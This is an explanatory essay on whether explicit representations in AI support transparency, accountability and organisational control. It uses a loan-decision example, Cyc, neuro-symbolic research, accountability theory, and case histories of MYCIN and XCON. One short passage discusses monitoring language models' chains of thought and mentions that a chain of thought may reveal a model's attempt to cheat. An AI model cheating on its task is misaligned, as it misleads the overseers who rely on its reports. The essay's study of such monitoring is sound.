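# Explicit representations in AI: what they do for transparency, accountability and long-term organisational control

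## What is claimed for explicit representations, and what accountability requires

An explicit representation is a part of an AI system that a person can read directly and that stands for something a person can name, such as a rule, a formula, a concept or a written step of reasoning. Engineers built the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s almost entirely from such parts. Specialists stated what they knew, and programmers wrote it as if-then rules. Neural networks instead learn from examples and store the result as large arrays of numbers. In the 1970s, the medical program MYCIN became the first well-known system to explain its reasoning. Since then, advocates of explicit representations have claimed that these let people trace a system's decisions, hold someone responsible for them and keep control of the system for years.

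### One loan decision in three forms

An invented loan applicant spends 45 per cent of her income on debt repayments, missed one payment in the past year, and has held her job for four years. A lender could store its lending policy in any of the forms below. In the network, *d* is the fraction of income spent on debt repayments, *m* is the number of missed payments, *j* is the number of years in the job divided by ten, and S is a standard function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1.

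| Form | What the lender's system contains | Result for this applicant | Debt share at which she would get the loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| If-then rule | IF debt share > 40% AND missed payments ≥ 1 THEN refuse | Both conditions hold: refuse | 40% or less |
| Points formula | 100 − debt share − 15 × missed payments + 3 × years in job; accept at 60 or more | 100 − 45 − 15 + 12 = 52: refuse | 37% or less |
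| Neural network weights | a = max(0, 2.1d + 0.7m − 1.3j + 0.2); b = max(0, −0.9d + 1.6m + 0.5j − 0.4); risk = S(1.1a + 0.6b − 1.5); refuse above 0.5 | a = 1.325, b = 0.995, risk = 0.64: refuse | About 13% or less |

All three refuse her, for different reasons. The points formula lets a strength offset a weakness, so three more years in the job would lift her score to 61 and get her the loan. Under the rule, those years would make no difference. The network is harder to describe. Anyone can redo its arithmetic on a pocket calculator, but neither *a* nor *b* matches anything a loan officer could name, and time in the job lowers the risk through *a* while raising it through *b*. A patient reader can still work out the net effect with eleven weights, but large networks have billions.

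If the lender publishes all eleven weights, it has achieved transparency, which here means that information about how a system works or decides is available, whether or not anyone can use it. Traceability is the ability to reconstruct afterwards which inputs and steps produced a particular decision. For traceability, the lender also needs records of the applicant's figures on the day of the decision and the version of the policy then in force.

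Faithfulness is the degree to which a displayed explanation matches the process that produced the output. Suppose the lender runs the network but sends the applicant a letter quoting the if-then rule. The letter states the correct outcome but misdescribes how the network reached it. She might cut her debt share to 39 per cent, reapply and be refused again. Such a letter is a post-hoc explanation, an account that a separate method produces after the decision. The last column of the table contains counterfactual explanations, which state what change in the input would have changed the decision.

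None of this supplies a justification, the reason why a rule or step is right, as distinct from the fact that the system applied it. The rule, for example, includes no reason for choosing 40 per cent rather than 45.

Language models write readable text on the way to an answer, called a chain of thought. This text looks like an explicit representation, but researchers have to test whether it is faithful, meaning that it accurately describes the model's computation. They also study its monitorability, the degree to which a reader can detect a given kind of behaviour from it. A chain of thought may reveal an attempt to cheat even if it gets details of the computation wrong.

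### The claim at its strongest

Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, make one of the strongest cases for explicit representations. Doug Lenat led Cyc, a four-decade project to write human common sense down in formal logic, and Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist and a critic of large language models. They list sixteen abilities that a trustworthy AI should have, starting with explanation. A user should be able to keep asking "Why is that?" and get a more fundamental answer each time, until the system reaches first principles. Every fact and rule used in those answers should have a known source. Lenat and Marcus concede that people seldom ask this much of each other, but they say Cyc can do it, with "a complete, auditable, step-by-step trace of its chain of reasoning" behind every argument for or against an answer.

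In their worked example, a person sees their daughter take her first step, and the program has to work out whether the person is smiling. It stores only general statements: people love their children, a daughter is one of a person's children, a first step is a significant accomplishment, the accomplishments of people you love make you happy, and happy people smile. The program starts by assuming that the person is not smiling, then combines statements two at a time. "Daughters are children" and "people love their children" yield "people love their daughters". Adding the situation yields "this person loves this daughter". About six steps later, the program reaches a contradiction, so it drops the assumption and concludes that the person is smiling. The list of steps explains the conclusion, and a reader who doubts it can look for a step to dispute.

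Readable steps can also be useful to specialists. In a project with the Cleveland Clinic, Cyc searched for a causal chain of about ten steps that could explain each noisy statistical link between patients' mutations and their diseases. The chains yielded intermediate predictions, such as a slightly raised vitamin D level, which data in the patient database could confirm or refute.

Lenat and Marcus acknowledge Cyc's limits. Nearly everything in Cyc is true only by default, so the system builds arguments rather than proofs, and a long chain of usually-true steps can end in an error. Its tens of millions of hand-written assertions took some 2,000 person-years and still leave gaps. Speed was the biggest problem. The general theorem prover, the only component that could in principle work on any statement in Cyc's readable language, timed out on more than a million queries in a row. The team switched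 it off about ten years before the paper. More than 1,100 specialised modules now do the reasoning, often on redundant copies of the knowledge in a faster format. For example, one module determines whether Austin is in the Milky Way by looking up an answer it computed in advance.

Even in Cyc, about the most explicit large system anyone has built, the statements an auditor reads are different from the structures the machine searches, and somebody has to make sure they agree. Lenat and Marcus base their case on Cyc's design and on worked examples, not on trials with auditors.

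### Joining neural networks to symbols

Lenat and Marcus want to combine hand-written logic with language models. Neuro-symbolic AI, the field that joins neural networks to symbolic reasoning, has pursued such combinations for decades. *AI beyond ChatGPT* (Garcez, 2025) describes the field's method as a cycle in which engineers extract a symbolic description from a partly trained network, reason formally about what the network has learned, and put the consolidated knowledge back before training continues.

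Garcez also offers a stricter test of explicitness than readability. A description is explicit if one can ask what would happen after a change without making the change. All three loan systems pass this test for changes to an applicant's figures, since anyone can rerun the network with a new debt share. They differ when the change is to the policy. A credit manager considering raising the threshold from 40 to 45 per cent knows at once which applicants that would affect, but one considering raising a weight from 0.7 to 0.8 has to run the network on every applicant to find out.

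*Symbols and Neurons* (Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, 2026), a systematic review in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, covers 273 studies from January 2017 to June 2025, selected from about 50,000 records. In 79 of them researchers extract rules or similar descriptions from a finished network, in 71 they feed symbolic knowledge into the training, and in 123 they make symbolic reasoning part of the running system. Studies with human subjects are "scarce", and explicit links to policy or risk controls appear only in "a minority of works". Researchers have mostly examined the symbols and how well they match the network. They have reported much less on whether people can use them, even though accountability is one of the benefits the field claims.

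Each approach also has a technical weakness that bears on the claim:

- Extracted rules only approximate the network. A short list misses unusual cases, and a list long enough to catch them stops being readable.
- Knowledge fed into training usually enters as a penalty. The training process minimises L + λL<sub>sym</sub>, where L measures errors on the task, L<sub>sym</sub> measures violations of the stated rules, and λ sets how much the violations count. A larger λ makes violations rarer without excluding them, so a lender that trained its network this way could not promise that the network obeys the 40 per cent rule.
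- Where symbolic reasoning runs as part of the system, the trace is genuine, but a neural component often supplies the premises. If it misreads a payslip, a flawless chain of logic follows from a wrong number.

Stan and colleagues add that symbolic form alone does not guarantee that people will understand a representation. A decision tree ten tests deep can be read line by line but may still overwhelm a layperson.

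### What accountability requires

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens (2007) defines accountability as a relation between an actor (a person or an organisation) and a forum, the body to which the actor must explain and justify its conduct. Courts, parliaments, audit offices and professional tribunals are forums. Much of the literature on algorithms has since adopted this definition, which is narrower than the usage in AI policy, where "accountability" often means little more than openness or good behaviour. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Consequences need not follow in every case, but they must be possible, since otherwise the actor is merely providing information. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens separates this mechanism from accountability as a virtue, the praise people give to conduct they find responsible.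 A company can claim that virtue for itself without answering to any forum.

For AI, this means that transparency alone does not provide accountability, because information can be public without any particular body examining it. Accountability is also only one form of control, in which a forum examines conduct afterwards. A manager who gives orders or sets a budget directs conduct in advance.

Bovens also describes the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to an organisation's conduct that outsiders cannot tell who did what. A forum can hold the organisation itself to account, or its head, or each person according to their contribution. Many people contribute to a loan formula too, including the analyst who fits it, the committee that approves it and the vendor that installs it.

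Definitions of accountability differ on what can be sanctioned. *Designing Accountable Systems* (Kacianka and Pretschner, 2021) compares Bovens's definition with that of the political scientist Staffan Lindberg, who limits the right to sanction to failures to give an account. A lender that candidly explains a terrible rule has therefore done its duty under Lindberg's definition, but under Bovens's the forum can still punish it for the rule.

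The word "responsible" needs similar care because it has three meanings. Causal responsibility is about what caused an outcome. Moral responsibility is about whether someone deserves blame for it, given what they knew and could have done. Legal responsibility depends on statute, contract or precedent. Suppose the lender's credit committee approved a threshold of 45 per cent, but an analyst typed 40. The applicant, at exactly 45, is refused a loan that the committee's threshold would have allowed. A trace of the decision shows that the threshold caused the refusal, and if the system also records the source of each rule, it shows who entered the number. Whether the analyst deserves blame depends on facts outside the system, such as whether the memo she copied from had a misprint. The lender may owe compensation regardless of who made the mistake.

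Kacianka and Pretschner call causality a prerequisite for accountability, and they distinguish general from particular causes. Texting makes accidents more likely, but that does not establish that Alice's texting caused her crash. Explicit representations are most useful for establishing particular causes. Even when a public body has caused a harm and deserves blame for it, however, a criminal court may be unable to hold it accountable. Bovens noted in 2007 that most European countries gave public bodies immunity from criminal liability, and that only Norway, Denmark and Ireland accepted such liability for both central and local government.

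### Four links in the claim

The claim that explicit representations bring transparency, accountability and lasting control is really a chain of four smaller claims.

1. The representation is faithful: what people read matches what the system computed.
2. The people who need it can follow it. For the loan that means the applicant and the branch employee, perhaps a judge, and later the engineer who inherits the code.
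3. Someone answers to a forum because of it. "Because" carries weight here, since an inquiry might have reached the same finding from emails and testimony.
4. The organisation can change the system as it intended. This is the test of organisational control, the ability to predict, correct and change a system over years, including after its authors have left.

Any of these can fail while the others hold. The lender's rule may be faithful and clear to everyone, but no regulator may ever ask about it. Or a court may punish the lender based on the rule, and the lender may then find that four other programs depend on the same threshold and nobody remembers why. The same four questions apply to every case below, from the expert systems of the 1970s to the AI agent incidents of 2026.

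### Two general objections

In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford (2018) dispute the assumption that seeing inside a system is enough to govern it. They list ten limits of transparency, most of which would apply even to a system whose rules were perfectly readable. Exposure achieves little against an organisation powerful enough to ignore it. An organisation can also disclose so much that the important information is hard to find. Disclosure leaves individuals to find and interpret the information, and if the system keeps changing, they see only a snapshot. Ananny and Crawford prefer examining a system's staff, institutions, data and software together to looking inside a single component.

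Advocates of explicit representations can answer part of this. One of the ten limits is that even the builders of a deep network may be unable to explain its behaviour, which does not apply to a 40 per cent threshold. The snapshot problem can be remedied by logging the version of the rules and any exceptions in force with each decision, as Stan and colleagues recommend. Indifference and unequal power have only an institutional remedy, a forum with the skill and authority to use what it sees. *Transparent to whom* likewise argues that nobody can hold algorithms accountable without a critical audience. Garcez agrees from the technical side and wants neuro-symbolic methods to be part of a wider system of internal audits, outside accreditation and investigative journalism. The objection therefore refutes the claim that readable rules are enough, but not the more modest claim that they help a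 forum that already exists and wants to act.

The other objection comes from computer scientists and lawyers. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) argues that disclosing source code is often neither sufficient nor necessary to show that a decision process is fair. It is not sufficient because laypeople cannot read code and experts often struggle to predict from it what a program will do. With machine learning, the code shows only the learning method, not the decision rule learned from the data. Even if the rule is disclosed, a person may still wonder whether it was applied in her own case. Disclosure can also expose private data or help tax cheats avoid an audit.

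Cryptography lets a lender prove that it followed its rule without disclosing it. The lender first publishes a commitment, a string of characters that fixes the rule without revealing it, so that any later substitution can be detected. With each decision, it then supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that the committed rule gives this result for this applicant's data, without revealing the rule or the data. Kroll and colleagues call the resulting property procedural regularity, meaning that the decision-maker applied the same announced rules consistently in every case. They apply the idea to the US diversity visa lottery, where applicants have to trust a random draw they cannot see. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem* describes a shift away from disclosing source code and data in efforts to make government algorithms transparent.

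Much of this does not apply to the loan rule, which is one line long and readable by most applicants. The doubt about whether the lender really used the rule does apply, and the cryptographic tools make that faithfulness link checkable, which readability cannot do. But they depend on somebody having stated beforehand what the system should do, and that statement is itself an explicit representation. They also cannot show that a rule is justified. As Kroll and colleagues acknowledge, procedural regularity does not make a practice good policy. An applicant who receives proof that the lender applied one secret threshold to everybody still cannot argue that the threshold is wrong. Somebody has to read the rule to make that argument, even if it is only a regulator sworn to secrecy.

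## MYCIN: a medical program that could show its rules but not the reasons for them

Researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN in the 1970s to advise physicians on treating serious infections. A physician typed in facts about a patient, and the program suggested which organisms might be responsible and which antibiotics to give. *Production Rules as a Representation for a Knowledge-Based Consultation Program* (Davis, Buchanan and Shortliffe, 1975) describes its task as choosing antibiotics for bacteremia, the presence of bacteria in the blood. The team later added meningitis. Clancey's *Use of MYCIN's Rules for Tutoring* reports that the program had about 450 rules after four years of work with physicians.

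Under a typical rule, if an organism is round and Gram-negative (a result of a standard laboratory stain), there is strong evidence, rated 0.8, that it is *Neisseria*. The 0.8 is a certainty factor, which measures how strongly someone should believe the conclusion if the premises are definitely true.

### Reading an explanation off the chain of rules

MYCIN worked by backward chaining. It started from a goal, such as identifying the organisms causing an infection, and collected every rule that concluded something about that goal. To apply a rule, the program had to establish its premises, so each premise became a new goal with its own rules. When the chain reached a fact the physician could supply, the program printed a question.

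Every question therefore appears because a rule needs the answer, which made explanation fairly easy to add. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a history by MYCIN's builders, Edward Shortliffe first added a debugging command that displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP. The team realised that physicians could use the same display in English. Randall Davis then turned it into a command called WHY and added a second, called HOW.

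Both commands rely on a record that the program builds during the consultation. Scott, Clancey and colleagues call it the history tree in *Methods for Generating Explanations*. It contains each goal, the rules the program tried, and the reason any rule failed. WHY moves up the tree, from a question to the rule that uses the answer and the goal that rule serves. HOW moves down, from a conclusion to whatever established it. When a physician in one example asks how the program established that an organism can grow with or without oxygen, the program cites rule 027. When asked about the Gram stain, it prints "You said so" and the number of the question the physician answered.

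Clancey (1981), in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, follows a longer chain in a consultation about a patient called J. Smith. Question 23 asks whether Smith is a compromised host, meaning someone whose defences against infection are weak. The physician types WHY three times before answering, and each request brings up the next rule:

| Rule | If | Then |
|---|---|---|
| 343 | The patient is not a compromised host | The patient is definitely not immunosuppressed |
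| 395 | The patient is not immunosuppressed | The patient has definitely not received corticosteroids |
| 543 | The infection is meningitis, only circumstantial evidence is available, the meningitis is bacterial, and the patient is receiving corticosteroids | The organism may be *E. coli* (0.4), *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (0.2) or *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (0.1) |

The display for rule 543 lists the first three premises as already established, leaving only the last, which concerns corticosteroids. When the physician answers no to question 23, the program concludes that Smith is not immunosuppressed and therefore has not received corticosteroids, so the rule fails. Afterwards, the physician can ask whether the program considered steroids and trace the answer back to question 23.

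In this exchange the program inferred the absence of steroids without asking about them. If the physician had known that Smith was taking steroids but did not consider that a weakened defence, the answer to question 23 would have led to a false conclusion, and the trace would show where the mistake occurred. Physicians could also ask why the program had rejected a diagnosis. In a case from Scott and colleagues, the program excluded streptococcus because the relevant rule requires a round organism and this one was rod-shaped.

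The explanations were unusually faithful because the program printed the rules it had run. Templates for about 60 building blocks translated the LISP into English. However, programmers wrote their knowledge of how the program selected rules directly into the explanation code, so anyone who changed the selection procedure also had to update that code. The procedure for choosing drugs was at first LISP code outside the rules, so the explanation routines could not explain it.

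### The tetracycline rule

William Clancey joined the project in January 1975 and that April wrote an essay about a rule he could read but not understand. The rule, as given in his 1981 report, forbids prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to a patient under 8. The reason is that the drug deposits in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, which people do not want. MYCIN's rules included neither the chemical process nor the objection to black teeth. A physician who typed WHY could see only the rule and the goal it served.

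Clancey gives the age as 7 in two later articles. A reader couldn't tell from the two versions alone which age is right, because that depends on when teeth form and how much discolouration matters.

A physician also needs to know the reason for a rule to judge when to make an exception. Tetracycline can discolour a child's teeth, but an infection might kill the child, so a physician with no other drug available may decide to prescribe it. As Clancey puts it, "You can deliberately break the rule because you understand it." Someone who sees only the prohibition cannot tell how much harm the drug would do.

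Clancey's other example is an outbreak of meningitis caused by *Coccidioides*, an organism patients normally picked up while travelling in California's San Joaquin Valley. One year, unusual winds carried it to the San Francisco Bay Area. MYCIN's rules could not diagnose these cases, but a physician who understood how the disease spreads could work out what had happened.

The reasons were hard to obtain, even from experts. When Clancey asked physicians to justify rules they followed, they often could not, or they answered slowly and tentatively. The intermediate steps in the reasoning are the same for nearly every patient, so an experienced physician does not need to go through them. Some rules, such as the rule that male patients are not pregnant, need little justification. The difficulty lies with rules that depend on a causal process in the body.

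It is unclear how much explanation is enough for a rule like the one about tetracycline. Clancey expands that rule into a chain in which the drug binds in growing bones, the teeth discolour, and this counts as an undesirable change in the body. Each link can be expanded again, and the explanation soon reaches the theory of chemical bonding. Lenat and Marcus want users to be able to keep asking why until they reach first principles. Clancey argues that people are usually satisfied much earlier, once an explanation connects to something they already accept.

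An explanation can satisfy a reader and still be false, so the reader's satisfaction is poor evidence that it is sound. For a long time, teachers told medical students that bacteria eat glucose, to help them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid suggests bacterial meningitis. Biologists have discredited this explanation, but it is still a good way to remember a useful rule.

### What the GUIDON project found

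Clancey examined the rules this closely because he was trying to teach with them. GUIDON, the tutoring program he built on MYCIN's rules, was running by early 1979. A medical student played the consulting physician, and GUIDON compared the student's questions and conclusions with MYCIN's on the same case. Clancey had assumed that rules good enough to give advice would also be good enough to teach with.

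Clancey (1986), in *From GUIDON to NEOMYCIN and HERACLES in Twenty Short Lessons*, describes the exchange that changed his mind. A student suggested that a 34-year-old patient might have a *Neisseria* infection and gave the patient's age as evidence. GUIDON replied that age was not evidence for this, although MYCIN had a rule linking *Neisseria* to patients aged 15 to 55. The program had not yet established the rule's other premises, and nothing identified age as the medically important one.

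GUIDON could not have treated every mention of age as evidence. Another rule suggests the bacterium *Diplococcus* if the patient is over 17 and an alcoholic. The age premise in that rule looks like medical evidence, but it only prevents the program from asking whether a child is an alcoholic.

Clancey groups the knowledge missing from the rules under three names:

- **Support** is the reason a rule holds. Steroids weaken the immune response, so organisms that normally live in the body can cause an infection. That is the argument behind rule 543.
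- **Structure** is the way facts and diagnoses relate to one another. MYCIN's rules mention *E. coli* repeatedly, but nothing in the program states that it is a bacterium.
- **Strategy** is the plan for deciding what to consider next, such as establishing that a patient has meningitis before asking whether it is bacterial.

Some of MYCIN's strategy was hidden in the order of a rule's premises. Rule 543 lists meningitis before bacterial meningitis, and the program tested them in that order. The order was deliberate, but the program could not report the reason for it. The order in which the program tried competing rules depended only on when someone had entered them. In one consultation it asked, in order, about neurosurgery, crowded housing, alcoholism, hospital infection, throat and ear infections, removal of the spleen, and burns. The questions about alcoholism and the spleen concern the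 same organism, but three unrelated questions separated them. A physician reading the trace could not tell which parts of the order were deliberate.

The certainty factors are also hard to interpret. Clancey explains in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* that they combine the strength of the evidence with the importance of considering a diagnosis when choosing treatment. The 0.4 for *E. coli* may partly reflect the danger of missing an *E. coli* infection. Hospital staff with better infection statistics would not know how much of the 0.4 to revise.

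One remedy is to store reasons alongside the rules. If a seriously burned patient has bacterial meningitis and the stain shows no organisms, Rule 578 gives *Pseudomonas* as a possible cause, with a certainty of 0.5. For GUIDON, the rule carried a paragraph on how bacteria colonise a burn over five days and a reference to a 1971 journal article. The entry also named the author, Dr Victor Yu, and gave the date of the last change, 8 September 1976. A hospital reviewing this rule would know whom to question and what evidence to check. But MYCIN did not use the paragraph in its reasoning. An error in the text would not have changed the program's conclusion, so only a person could keep the rule and its explanation in agreement.

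### Why other people struggled to change the rules

MYCIN's designers chose a simple, uniform format partly to make the rules easy to modify, but Clancey found that people who hadn't written the rules struggled to modify them. When his group reorganised the rules into a successor called NEOMYCIN, they needed many hours with the original authors to work out what their parts were for.

Rule 500, for example, divides the protein level in the spinal fluid into five ranges and assigns certainties to different types of meningitis in each, using eighteen numbers in all. An expert summarised the idea by saying that a low level suggests a viral infection, and a high one suggests a bacterial or fungal infection or tuberculosis. A newcomer can read all eighteen numbers without finding that principle, and so won't know which ones to change when the evidence changes.

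The meanings of terms also drifted as authors added rules. "Significance", for example, came to cover both evidence of infection and a culture free of contamination. The program still gave correct answers, so no one had to notice the change.

Clancey drew his evidence from his own close study of one program and did not test whether newcomers could edit it. The work on NEOMYCIN is still useful evidence, because an organisation has to be able to control a system after its authors leave, and here the team needed them back. Digital Equipment Corporation faced the maintenance problem on a larger scale with XCON, which had thousands of rules.

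The trace was valuable to MYCIN's developers, who already knew much of what the rules left out. Clancey (2019) recalls that the team used it every day to refine its models of disease and diagnosis.

NEOMYCIN separated the medical facts from the procedure for making a diagnosis and expressed both in forms that other programs could examine. This supplied much of the structure and strategy that MYCIN lacked. In one version the team also rewrote the rule interpreter, the part that runs the rules, as explicit rules. The program became about ten times slower and, according to Clancey, the procedure became too obscure to read or maintain. The team went back to the original interpreter.

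### Clancey's revision of 1993

Clancey published his report in *Artificial Intelligence* in 1983. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) kept the division into strategy, structure and support but changed his view of what support is. He had thought of it as objective documentation of why a rule is correct. He now called it a design rationale, which helps people improve a model by recording what was wrong with the previous version when people used it. People can offer many such rationales for or against the same rule, and how convincing they are changes with circumstances.

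A hypothetical rationale for the tetracycline rule might record that an earlier version had recommended the drug for a five-year-old, that a physician had objected, and that the team had chosen an age limit over a warning. This would help whoever edited the rule next, though it would not prove that the age limit was right.

Clancey also reconsidered what makes a program transparent. He had once labelled his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows", but later decided the label should have described it as the team's representation of what three physicians knew. Whether a design works as a "glass box" depends on how it fits the practices of the people using it. Clancey could read the tetracycline rule but found it puzzling, whereas it was clear to a physician who knew about the drug's effect on teeth.

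The revision is persuasive, but some reasons are still questions of fact. One is whether tetracycline deposits in growing teeth. If it did not, the rule would lose its main support. But someone has to judge whether avoiding black teeth is worth withholding the drug from a particular child, and be prepared to defend that judgement, because the facts alone do not settle it.

### Tracing a decision and justifying it

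The difference matters most when something goes wrong. Suppose a child dies of an infection after a physician follows the program's advice not to use tetracycline. If someone typed the age as 6 when the patient was 16, the trace shows the wrong entry. If the child really was 6, it shows the tetracycline rule. A tribunal would still have to decide whether the program should have made an exception to the rule, which depends on the severity of the infection, the other drugs available and the harm to teeth. The trace helps by identifying the disputed rule among the program's 450, but it doesn't give the reasons for or against applying it.

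MYCIN's builders wanted it to explain its advice partly because physicians are morally and legally responsible for acting on that advice. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* describes a survey of 200 physicians in which good explanations were the most important requirement for a clinical advice program. A displayed rule is enough for a physician who knows the medicine behind it and needs only a reminder, but a less experienced physician would be accepting responsibility for a rule they could not judge. MYCIN never entered routine clinical use, so no court or professional tribunal had to decide what a physician in that position should have known.

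## XCON: keeping thousands of rules under control at Digital Equipment Corporation

XCON was an expert system that Digital Equipment Corporation, an American computer manufacturer, used from January 1980 to configure customers' orders. Like MYCIN, it consisted of readable if-then rules, but it went into daily use, and Digital had to keep changing the rules as its products changed. Its history is therefore a test of the claim that explicit representations let an organisation keep control of a system for years.

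Digital let customers choose from hundreds of components, so most of the computers it sold were one of a kind. Some orders left out an essential part or included parts that could not work together. Employees called technical editors checked each order and drew diagrams for the technicians who assembled the machine. Mistakes in this kind of work could be expensive. A page on XCON from the University of Auckland describes computer installations, though not Digital's, that waited weeks for missing cables, some of which had to be flown in from Brazil.

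Digital had tried and failed several times to automate the task with conventional programs. The program that succeeded came from Carnegie Mellon University. *R1* (McDermott, 1980), a paper by its builder, describes it under its original name. A configurer had to know about 420 components, some eight relevant properties of each, and the constraints on combining them. One constraint concerns backplanes, the panels of slots that hold circuit boards. A box has room for five small backplanes, and a large one can usually replace two small ones. It cannot replace the second and third, because those two draw on different voltage regulators and all the boards in a backplane must share a regulator. Without that reason, the rule would be as puzzling as MYCIN's rule about tetracycline.

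### How the program ran

MYCIN worked backwards from a goal. XCON used forward chaining, which starts from the known facts and applies whichever rules fit them. Its working memory held the components on the order and the configuration built so far. The program then repeated a cycle:

1. Match: find every rule whose conditions fit the working memory.
2. Choose: if several rules fit, select one.
3. Act: carry out that rule, for example by placing a circuit board, and update the working memory.

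The cycle ended when no rule fitted or when a rule stopped the program. For the second step, XCON relied heavily on a preference for special cases. If one rule used all of another's facts and at least one more, the program applied the rule with more facts, on the assumption that someone had written it for that situation. According to McDermott's *The Formative Years* (1981), a typical order took about 1,000 steps, with an average of three possible paths at each.

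Each subtask had its own group of rules. Neumann (1988), in *Configuration Expert Systems*, reproduces a rule that adds a power supply to an order. Most of its conditions are about hardware: a certain module is in the cabinet, there is space for a power supply, and none is available yet. The first condition, however, only keeps the rule inactive unless the program's current subtask is assigning a power supply.

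### From 250 rules to 6,200

The early counts below come from McDermott's history. The later ones come from Polit's *R1 And Beyond*, a Digital employee's account in *AI Magazine* (1985), and from *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987).

| Date | Rules | State of the program |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | A prototype that configures simple orders |
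| September 1979 | 750 | Ready for testing by Digital |
| June 1980 | 500 | Rewritten in a newer version of its language |
| December 1980 | 850 | Several new abilities |
| By 1985 | 2,500 | Configures all VAX-11 computers made in the United States |
| 1987 | 6,200 | About half the rules change every year |

In late 1979, six experts checked the program's work on 50 orders and found 12 mistakes, ten of them at a finer level of detail than human editors normally worked out. Regular use was harder, and from May to December 1980 factory staff reported problems with about 40 per cent of orders. The reports fell fairly evenly into five classes: wrong component data, wrong rules, missing rules, input errors and mistaken complaints. The rules were therefore at fault in about one order in six, and even with perfect rules, staff would have reported problems with nearly a quarter of orders.

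The program improved, and by 1986 it had processed 80,000 orders with 95 to 98 per cent accuracy and was saving Digital an estimated $25 million a year, according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*.

In these first years, readable rules delivered much of what their advocates promise. In his 1980 report, McDermott called refining and extending the system "quite easy", and his history gives examples. In July 1980 a factory manager complained that XCON added missing parts to incomplete orders, although doing so had been one of the main reasons for building it. The factory preferred to assemble what it could and ask the customer about the rest. About 50 new rules made the program configure such orders a second time, leaving out the components that lacked required parts. The change took less than a person-month.

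Digital's own staff also learned to do this work. New maintainers, some with almost no programming experience, became proficient in the language in about three months and could then correct the rules when faults appeared. In October 1980 two Digital employees extended the program to a second model of computer. MYCIN's rules were harder to hand over because Clancey's group needed the original authors to explain them.

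### Three readable rules and an unwanted cabinet

Soloway and colleagues report that by 1987 XCON performed satisfactorily but was increasingly difficult to change. If half of 6,200 rules change in a year, maintainers deal with about 60 a week. Much of this change came from new products, which any program doing the same job would have had to keep up with. The difficulty of making each change had a separate cause, which a small invented example can show.

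| Rule | If | Then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A disk drive is waiting, and the cabinet has a free bay | Put the drive in the bay |
| 2 | A disk drive is waiting, and the cabinet has no free bay | Add a second cabinet to the order and put the drive in it |
| 3 | A disk drive is waiting, the cabinet has a free bay, and a backup battery is waiting | Put the battery in the bay |

Suppose the program at first has only rules 1 and 2. An order includes a disk drive and a backup battery, and the cabinet has one free bay. Rule 1 applies, so the drive goes into the bay. No rule applies after that, and the factory ships the battery separately.

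An engineer then adds rule 3 so that the battery will be installed along with the drive it protects. On the same order, rules 1 and 3 now both fit. Rule 3 uses both of rule 1's facts and one more, so the program treats it as the special case and puts the battery in the last bay. On the next cycle, rule 1 no longer fits but rule 2 does, so the customer gets a bill for a second cabinet even though nobody has edited rule 1 or rule 2. Testing the new rule on an order with two free bays would not have revealed the problem.

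The engineer can repair rule 3 by changing its first condition to "no disk drive is waiting", so that the drive always goes in first. But the new condition controls the order of work and has nothing to do with where a battery can go. Someone who reads it five years later may mistake it for an electrical requirement.

XCON had the same trouble on a much larger scale. Some of its control knowledge was easy to see, since 96 of the 480 rules in McDermott's 1980 report only started a subtask. But developers also used what Neumann calls "diverse tricks" to force rules to run in a particular order, and they let some rules serve more than one situation. People who later changed a rule could not be sure of its original purpose. Grouping rules by subtask limited which ones could interfere with one another, but the program returned to the same subtask repeatedly, so a change made for one occasion could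 affect the others. In one trace that Neumann reproduces, the program entered the power-supply subtask six times in 200 cycles.

XCON's language gave priority to rules for special cases, but it could fail to identify them. Yen, Juang and MacGregor (1991), in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, call XCON's maintenance a "nightmare" and illustrate the problem with a textbook puzzle about a monkey and some bananas. One rule has the monkey fetch a ladder to reach an object on the ceiling. A programmer adds another for objects fixed to the ceiling, such as a fan, so that the monkey gives up. The second rule is clearly an exception to the first, but XCON's language identified exceptions by comparing the number of condition elements, which was the same for both. A programmer would therefore struggle to predict which rule the program would apply.

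*A trade-off between domain knowledge and problem-solving method* describes this as a general weakness of such systems. People could add rules very easily, but the additions "invariably affected the prior performance of the system". McDermott added major abilities with virtually no change to the existing rules, but this does not necessarily contradict the paper, because the outcome can change even when the old rules need no editing, as it did in the battery example.

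XCON's rules were faithful, because the program ran the same rules that people read. They did less well on Garcez's test of whether a reader can work out the effect of a change without making it. A reader can do this for Rule 3 in isolation, but when the rule is one of thousands, a maintainer may have to run the program to see what a change does.

### Rewriting the rules in RIME

Digital responded by developing a new rule language, RIME, and writing XCON's successor in it. Developers assigned each rule to a "problem space", a named subtask, so that rules with a common purpose stayed together. They could also give a problem space a standard method. In Neumann's simplified account, a typical method has four steps: propose possible actions, eliminate the unsuitable ones, apply what remains, and evaluate whether the subtask is finished. Templates restricted the forms a rule could take, which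 kept developers from inventing their own tricks.

In RIME, one rule could propose installing the disk drive and another the battery. An elimination rule would reject the battery as long as a drive needed the last bay. The decision about order would then be in a separate rule, where a maintainer would know to look for it. In NEOMYCIN, Clancey had similarly separated medical facts from the procedure for using them.

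Digital was still writing the new version of XCON when Soloway and colleagues evaluated RIME's potential to make it easier to maintain, so they could not draw on years of changes to the finished system. RIME could plausibly help because it addresses the hidden control that made the old rules hard to edit, but it could not reduce the number of new products.

In *RIME*, Bachant (1988) describes the language as a programming methodology and a step towards a tool for collecting knowledge from experts. She found that this tool was not yet feasible. People understood XCON's task well enough to use the program every day, but that understanding "appears incomplete" for designing the tool. By then Digital had been writing down the knowledge behind the task for about eight years.

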